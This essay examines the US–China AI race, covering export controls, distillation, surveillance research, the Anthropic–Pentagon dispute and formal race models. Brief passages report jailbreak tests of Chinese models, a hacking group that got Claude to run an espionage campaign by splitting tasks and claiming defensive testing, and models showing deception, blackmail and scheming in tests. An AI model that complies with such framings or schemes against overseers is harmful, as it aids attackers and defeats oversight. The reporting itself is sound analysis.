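The simplest way around the controls is to smuggle the chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Anthropic also cites reports by the US government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. House Democrats want records of how officials handled a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

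Renting chips was easier because it was mostly legal until November 2026. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Financial Times reported, in a story Anthropic cites, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

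Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a laboratory use fewer chips. The laboratory gets some of the benefit of the money and experiments that went into the stronger model without access to its weights. American companies try to block this, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories respond by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation still takes a fair amount of compute, and a laboratory that relied on it alone would struggle to overtake the model it was copying.

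Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If Graphistry is right, Z.ai copied from GPT-5.5 within eight weeks of its release. The evidence that distillation happens is stronger than the evidence that it explains most of China's progress. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that spares laboratories from building their own supply of training data. But the American companies that complain about it have not shown how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

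### H200 sales and the November rule

Washington also allows some chip sales to China that it could block, but Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the licensed H200. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. A company that could rent newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia also had less reason to buy an older one. If Chinese firms still order few H200s once the November rule makes renting difficult, Beijing's preference for Chinese chips is the likelier explanation.

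Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office. Anyone who sells or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 chip rates at a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, while companies train frontier models on many thousands.

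Several provisions are there to stop obvious dodges:

- Data centres that share work through a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a large Chinese customer between connected sites.
- The rule covers a chip that is already abroad if its owner starts using it for Chinese customers.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

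The new licence requirement for sales to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the transaction. That gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The rule also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chips worldwide, including its controls on exporting the weights of some models.

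John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way of closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". On paper, the rule closes the most important loophole. But it depends on what sellers know about their customers, and a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of compute at several unconnected sites. It also does nothing about distillation. Even with good enforcement, the effect on Chinese models will not show until well into 2027, because companies can keep using their existing capacity over the winter and models take months to train.

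### Do the controls help China build its own chips?

Critics of the controls argue that China will respond by making its own chips, and that the United States will then lose both the market and its leverage. The low demand for H200s and the measurements that show Chinese models catching up in 2026, more than three years after Washington began tightening its chip controls in October 2022, both fit this argument.

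Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a large chip investment fund years before the controls. Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute, which they blame on export controls, is one of the main things holding them back. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own.

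The executive would presumably like to buy the chips, and so has a reason to play down the risk of dependence. Still, the remark weakens the case for selling H200s to keep China dependent on American technology. If China will build its own chips whether or not it can import them, selling it H200s provides compute now and gains the United States little leverage later.

Anthropic's history leaves out demand for Chinese chips, though. Beijing's early programmes show that the government wanted a chip industry, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips while they could get better ones from Nvidia. The export controls created customers for Huawei, and a factory with guaranteed customers can keep making mediocre chips for years while it learns to make better ones.

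The controls can therefore slow Chinese laboratories in the 2020s and strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2028, as Anthropic does, will accept that tradeoff, but there is more reason to worry about it if the contest lasts decades. The evidence for the short-term effect is better, because Chinese executives are already complaining about it, while nobody can yet observe how much the controls will speed up the growth of China's chip industry.

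### Who is using the models?

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called the adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight alternatives.

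Price is a large part of the attraction of Chinese models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, on seven sets of tasks. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of them, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found Chinese open-weight models much cheaper to use and about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A business that uses AI to sort its customers' emails may care more about price than about a four-month lag.

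None of this shows that Chinese models dominate. Anthropic says that businesses still use open-weight Chinese models less than closed American ones, and popularity varies widely between models. CAISI found that in the month after its release in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads from the main public library of models as OpenAI's open-weight model had in its first month. But downloads are a poor measure of use, since one download can serve a single student or a bank with a million customers.

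There is less evidence for countries other than the United States and China. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028 describes Huawei and Alibaba data centres all over the world's poorer countries, but this isn't based on a count of data centres. The lower prices of Chinese models should be a bigger advantage where incomes are lower, but that is an inference.

Use of its models also benefits China less than it might seem to. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers, where Beijing cannot switch it off and the developer may earn nothing. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. China could still gain influence indirectly, because engineers build products around a model's behavior, and that behavior may reflect its government's rules. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish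 and Arabic. This would matter more to a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore than to an American delivery company, which may not be affected at all.

### What is a lead of a few months worth?

A lead of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that pace, a leader L months ahead can do tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long as its follower can.

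| Follower's lag | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of | Follower's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 102 | 16 minutes |

On these figures, if the lead grew from eight months to 24, the rival's AI could do a quarter of an hour's work instead of most of a day's. This is the best argument that Anthropic's proposed lead would differ in kind from the present one.

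The calculation has several weaknesses. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from those whose answers a tester can check, so the result may not carry over to running a factory or planning a campaign. A model that fails half the time is not ready to work alone. Tasks ten times as long are not ten times as valuable, and being able to do them does not make an army ten times as strong. The pace may also change. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and growth to 27 hours over the next 20 months means it doubled every 4.2 months, though METR has since moved to harder tasks. At that rate, a 12-month lead amounts to a factor of about seven instead of ten.

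A ratio is also the wrong measure for dangers that begin at a particular level of ability. Mythos Preview could build complete software attacks without human help in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 could do it by August. Using simple techniques, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic got past the Chinese model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had about four months' head start on anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3, and further American progress during those months did not lengthen it.

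## Do democracies use AI more responsibly than autocracies?

The argument for a democratic lead assumes that governments answerable to voters will use advanced AI with more restraint than governments that are not. Some evidence supports this. Chinese police have used facial recognition to suppress protest, and in published tests Chinese models have complied with dangerous requests far more often than American ones. But democracies buy AI surveillance too, and in 2026 the US defence department blacklisted an American company that refused to lift two limits on the military's use of its model.

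### Does AI help to suppress protest?

The best evidence comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with government procurement records of what each local police force bought and when.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

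It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They used local conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture should have had. Then they checked whether the prediction held equally well in places with a lot of police AI and places with little.

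Protest-friendly conditions raised unrest less in prefectures where the police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in those conditions raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had built up both AI and cameras, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, so the result probably isn't just a sign of competent local government.

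The weather is as good as random, but the amount of AI each police force owned was not random, so some other feature of the heavy buyers could explain part of the result. In the simplest version of the test, the estimate is also barely distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues show that AI has probably contributed to China's political stability, but they do not conclude that it is the main reason for it.

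They also found that repression was good for the industry. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably because police contracts bring in money and give firms access to huge amounts of surveillance video to train their systems on. The finding gives reason to doubt that autocracy will stifle Chinese innovation and so preserve the democratic lead without further effort.

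### Who buys and sells AI surveillance?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies made 215, but their buyers differed. After adjusting for China's trade in other advanced technologies, they found that Chinese companies were about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to decline at the same time.

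American companies still sold to autocracies and weak democracies. The average such country in the sample made 0.8 deals with American suppliers and 2.2 with Chinese ones. The true American figure could be higher, because the data come largely from public announcements and companies may not announce sales that would embarrass them. The economists also compared China with the rest of the world excluding American exports, and China's exports still skewed toward these governments, but that comparison doesn't test whether the American figure is accurate.

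Companies in other democracies sell the technology too. In Saudi Arabia, where Huawei has a contract to build "safe cities", the British arms manufacturer BAE has supplied systems for intercepting internet traffic and Japan's NEC provides facial-recognition cameras, according to *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022). European and American vendors have exported AI surveillance tools to China, where some reached an entity in Xinjiang.

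In a 2019 index, Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. His *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* lists 97 countries as known users, 52 of them democracies. Both counts are now old. They also record only whether a government has the tools, and the 2022 index does not separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Advanced democracies would score highly even if they behaved well, because most are rich and their newspapers can report on what the police buy.

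Some democracies use AI irresponsibly. Feldstein describes Indian police using facial recognition to track down protesters, and Israel's army combining it with smartphones and video cameras to monitor Palestinians. In January 2026, The Decoder noted that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses Palantir's software to track down migrants. Palantir is also one of the partners through which Anthropic's model, Claude, runs on classified government networks.

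In a footnote to the export study, Beraja and colleagues report no decline in the quality of elections when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance AI. This is the finding that best supports the democratic side. Elections got worse only in countries with weak institutions, although both groups imported the same Chinese products. Mature democracies are also richer, so institutions may not be the whole explanation. If they are most of it, the outcome depends mainly on whether a country's courts, legislature and press can restrain the people who operate the cameras.

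### How strong are the checks in the United States?

American companies build most of the leading models, so whether democracies use AI more responsibly depends heavily on how well American institutions can restrain a president. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compiles scores from three organisations that rate democracies, all of which recorded a decline in the United States in 2025.

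| Year | V-Dem (0 to 1) | Freedom House (0 to 100) | Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.85 | 90 | 8.05 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |

The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, recorded by far the steepest fall, moving the United States from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in a single year and reclassifying it from a liberal democracy to an electoral one. The United States now scores below every other G7 member. According to Pew Research Center, V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president are at their lowest in more than a century.

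Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* records a milder decline and still rates the United States as Free. China scored 9 out of 100 on the same scale the year before. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem classifies China as an autocracy.

These scores, which some academics have criticised, rest largely on expert judgement. The raters agree that American democracy has declined but disagree about how much. The United States remains far more democratic than China on every scale, but V-Dem's experts saw the largest losses in checks on the executive, which advocates of democratic leadership rely on to prevent abuse. They did not reassess American elections for 2025, because V-Dem scores those only in national election years. The November 2026 midterms will count in the next edition.

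The Polity Project, whose scores the economists used to sort countries in the export study, has rated the United States more harshly. It cut the country's score from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, on a scale from −10 to +10. The economists' cut-off groups a country at +5 with the weak democracies and autocracies. In January 2025 the project said the United States was no longer a democracy, though the project has lacked steady funding and has stopped publishing annual updates.

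### Which uses should a democracy refuse?

Some advocates of a democratic lead in AI also worry that democracies might misuse it. Amodei ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors who might misuse powerful AI. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens, but he fears that someone could use AI to get round these safeguards because so few people are needed to operate it. He adds that the safeguards are already eroding in some countries.

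He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He therefore calls domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He considers fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on grand strategy harder cases, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests oversight that may have to involve branches of government other than the executive.

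Amodei does not think existing law is enough. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but it would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He therefore supports new civil-liberties legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, and would then use the precedent to build an international taboo.

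The rule is easier to accept than to apply. It barely covers what a democracy does to foreigners. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and The Decoder observes that he treats tools he would ban at home as legitimate against adversaries abroad. Somebody also has to decide when a democracy has begun to resemble its enemies. If the government decides, the rule restrains only governments already willing to be restrained. If a supplier decides, a private company is setting limits on an elected government, as Anthropic was within weeks of the essay's publication.

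### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

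Amodei refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the defence department.) He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and said that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

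He objected to autonomous weapons only for now, writing that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's AI is too unreliable to power them. He had offered to work with the department to make it more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

According to Amodei, officials had threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that he said the government had reserved for adversaries and never applied to an American company. He said they had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to remove the limits. He pointed out that officials were treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

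The Pentagon described its demand as modest. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, dismissed talk of sinister plans as a fake narrative and said the department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". He said no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. One democratic argument for his position is that Americans elected the president and Congress writes the laws, while nobody elected Amodei. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, but said its two exceptions concerned broad categories of use.

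When the talks failed, Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal rules.

In August a federal judge in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain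 risk*). That fear has some basis, because a company that can update a model can change what it will do, and an army needs to know that its equipment will work.

But the department could have dealt with the problem by buying from someone else. The label goes further and bars its other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive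 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it would probably agree to rehear this one.

This is not an encouraging test of whether democratic institutions hold the lines Amodei drew. The limits came from a contract. No statute or court had imposed them in that form, and they lasted until the customer objected. According to Amodei, the department now deals only with AI companies that accept any lawful use, so its remaining suppliers cannot keep such limits. That leaves existing law to protect Americans from AI surveillance by their own military, and that law allows the purchases of records that worried him. Congress could close that gap, and Amodei says members of both parties have opposed the practice.

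Even so, the dispute would have been hard to imagine in China. Anthropic refused the government in public, sued it and won one of its two cases. Beraja and colleagues write that the Chinese authorities detained Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, for months after he angered the Communist Party.

### Are American laboratories more careful?

Restraint matters in laboratories as well as in governments. Laboratories decide which tests to run before they release a model and how well to protect it against misuse. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories do both less well, although a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about the risks. In 2025, it says, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

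CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, gave models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its training to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, while American reference models complied with 8 percent.

The requests were overtly malicious, so it is hard to argue that the Chinese model was merely avoiding needless refusals. But the figures measure resistance to a well-known jailbreak. They don't show how often the models would help an ordinary user who made a dangerous request without a jailbreak, or how well the American models would resist one that their developers had never seen.

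Later Chinese models have not clearly done better. In an independent assessment from April 2026, cited by Anthropic, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. Anthropic's researchers usually got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, despite the company's two-week delay for safety work. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train away its safeguards.

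Much of this evidence comes from the American government or from a competitor of the Chinese laboratories. The gap on CAISI's test is so wide that bias alone probably does not explain it, but the size of the gap on other tests is uncertain. A gap also does not show that democracy is the cause. American laboratories have more money and chips for safety work, and they mostly sell access to models they run themselves, which lets them watch for abuse. With only two countries to compare, nobody can separate these advantages from the effect of the political system.

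American models also have serious faults. Amodei writes that AI systems have shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking the software around them, and that Anthropic has seen such misbehaviour when testing its own models. A laboratory that looks for failures and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither, so a longer list of American failures would not show that American models are worse. Publishing failures is some evidence of better practice, although it doesn't make the models safe.

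Autocracies can also misuse AI models built in democracies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. They had broken the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive security testing.

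Anthropic noticed the hackers' activity, closed their accounts and published a report on what had happened. It could not have cut them off if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers. But they got their capable model from an American company, whose safeguards at first failed to stop them. Amodei later cited shutting down such attacks as one of Anthropic's contributions to America's lead, though in this case China's security services may have benefited from that lead.

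### Do democracies correct their mistakes?

The evidence suggests that mature democracies currently use AI more responsibly than China does. The difference is clear in domestic repression and smaller, or less certain, in exports and safety practice. But a lead meant to last for years would outlive the current governments, so the case for democratic leadership depends more on whether democracies are better at finding and correcting their own abuses than on how they behave now.

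History offers some evidence that democracies correct their abuses of surveillance. American agencies once used electronic surveillance to monitor and harass civil rights activists, protesters and Native American organisations. The abuses led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, which set rules for when such surveillance was allowed, as Feldstein recounts. But in 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Congress stopped that programme two years later. Both corrections came after years of abuse, and the second depended on a leak for which the government charged Snowden with espionage.

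Countries can also recover from democratic decline. The V-Dem Institute counts 18 countries that are becoming more democratic, including Brazil and Poland, where voters removed governments that had weakened institutions. China's government changes course too, sometimes abruptly, but its citizens cannot force it to.

None of these cases involved AI of the kind Amodei describes. They also give less reason for confidence about the United States, because the institutions that would have to correct its government are the ones whose scores have fallen most. The evidence that democracies correct themselves, despite good precedents, is therefore weaker than the evidence about how they behave now.

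Courts can also be too slow to keep up with AI. More than eight months after Hegseth's designation, they had not settled whether it was lawful. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would have grown about fivefold in that time.

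## Does a larger lead make the competition safer?

Dario Amodei wants the United States to be well ahead in AI, both to keep powerful AI away from autocrats and because he thinks a lead would give American companies time to be careful. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that if the United States and China are level, both will keep pushing because every advance is worth so much economically and militarily. Americans who propose safety rules then hear that China will jump ahead, an objection he called "absolutely correct". But a country two years ahead, he argued, could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months in front.

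A country can widen its lead by going faster, which leaves less time for caution, or by holding its rival back. Amodei favoured export controls because they hold the rival back. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on the two scenarios for 2028 relies on the same argument.

Amodei said the plan "may be futile". It also depends on American law, because American companies race against each other as well as against China, and one that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals. He answered that a single law can bind all the American companies, while nothing comparable binds the United States and China.

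His argument includes predictions about how rivals behave. Researchers have been building formal models of such races since at least 2013, but they disagree about the effect of a lead.

### A model in which a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

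A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The laggard can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, by a margin of more than Δ.

- If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), where s is the leader's level of precaution.
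- If the laggard undercuts the leader, it wins with precautions of just under s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of about s − Δ.

A rival gains by undercutting the leader whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can work this out, so it wins by setting its precautions at Δ/e, or by taking full precautions if Δ/e is more than 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e).

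A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none. The table gives the risk for some smaller leads.

| Size of the lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Between bitter enemies, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 percent to 20, which is the effect Amodei hopes for. But cutting enmity to a quarter of its level reduces the risk as much as quadrupling the lead. If a government doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by measures that also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60 percent.

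In this model, only the lead over the nearest rival matters, whatever that rival's nationality. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a later model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which fragmentation shifts an industry's resources towards speed. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than either is to DeepSeek, so a national lead of a year or two would do little to slow them unless something also restrained them at home.

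### When the follower gambles

In the two-team example, the laggard never wins. It knows it is behind, and the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race that the laggard can win.

Two states are learning about a dangerous technology. Their knowledge grows from level one to level three, and the technology is completely safe only at level three. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. A deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states. The risk of disaster is highest when a state deploys the most powerful version it knows how to build, because it has had the least time to understand that version.

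A state stuck at level one can compete only by using a technology it barely understands. If it catches up to level two, it can get the same performance at less risk. A tie can therefore be safer than a gap. This happens, roughly, when enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's inferior technology works exceeds a certain threshold. Below the threshold, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and either a tie is more dangerous than a gap or neither state takes any risk.

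The political scientists compare this to the end of a foot race. Runners who are neck and neck can hope to win honestly, and those who are far behind give up. Runners who are a little way behind are tempted to take a shortcut because it could still win them the race. So as the lead grows, the danger may rise at first, then fall once the rival is too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile.

China's laboratories appear close enough to the lead to keep competing rather than give up. They are months behind, and their models are good enough to break into software. But nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether the present gap is in the dangerous range, or whether a gap of 12 to 24 months would be outside it. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap between great powers. They write that reducing enmity may work better, and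 in their model more enmity never makes the race safer.

Another of their results complicates Amodei's plan to use a lead for safety work. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states hold back the most powerful version while one is ahead if each deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start deploying a version they had been afraid to use. Larger improvements do reduce the danger, so a leader with a six-month lead would need to spend it on a problem it could largely solve.

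There is a little experimental evidence about competitors who fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Each unsafe move increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

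In a reanalysis of the data, players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). A stronger pattern was that a player's odds of making an unsafe move nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI that escaped human control could harm everyone.

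### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is mostly about whether a follower can still win. In the 2013 model, the competitor with the highest score always wins, so a follower that knows it will lose has no reason to take risks, and only the leader's precautions matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that either state might succeed in any period, so both states' precautions matter.

Each assumption fits some uses of AI better than others. If AI improves itself so quickly that the leader is bound to finish first, a larger lead should let it take more care. If the competition is over uses such as cyberweapons or autonomous drones, a follower could deploy a powerful, poorly understood system regardless of what the leader was doing.

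*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they fear a catastrophe enough. When one is clearly ahead and the fear is moderate, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing. That would support Amodei's prediction about the leader, but the follower's mistakes could still cause a catastrophe. Both pause if each thinks that losing control of AI would be far worse than losing the race.

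Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, whose forecasts vary widely. Still, the model draws attention to whether the follower also fears the technology, which a lead cannot ensure.

A leader might offer the follower something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries, so that both sides have an interest in keeping it. Whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between them if preeminence is very valuable. Amodei's original offer to share the benefits of AI partly resembled this pact. He has since become more sceptical of such bargains, and a strategy that relies on denying China chips leaves less to trade.

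### Is it safer to know how far ahead you are?

A government can use a lead for caution only if it knows it has one. But in the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes disaster more likely. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies and their capabilities are drawn at random from a range of 0 to 2. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 33 percent if each knows only its own, and to 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability cannot tell whether skimping on safety would gain it anything, but two teams that know they are close will both skimp.

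Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). When rivals learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and ease off, while others find that they are close and cut their precautions. On balance, open information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. The 2013 model assumes the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins, and this explains much of the difference between the two results.

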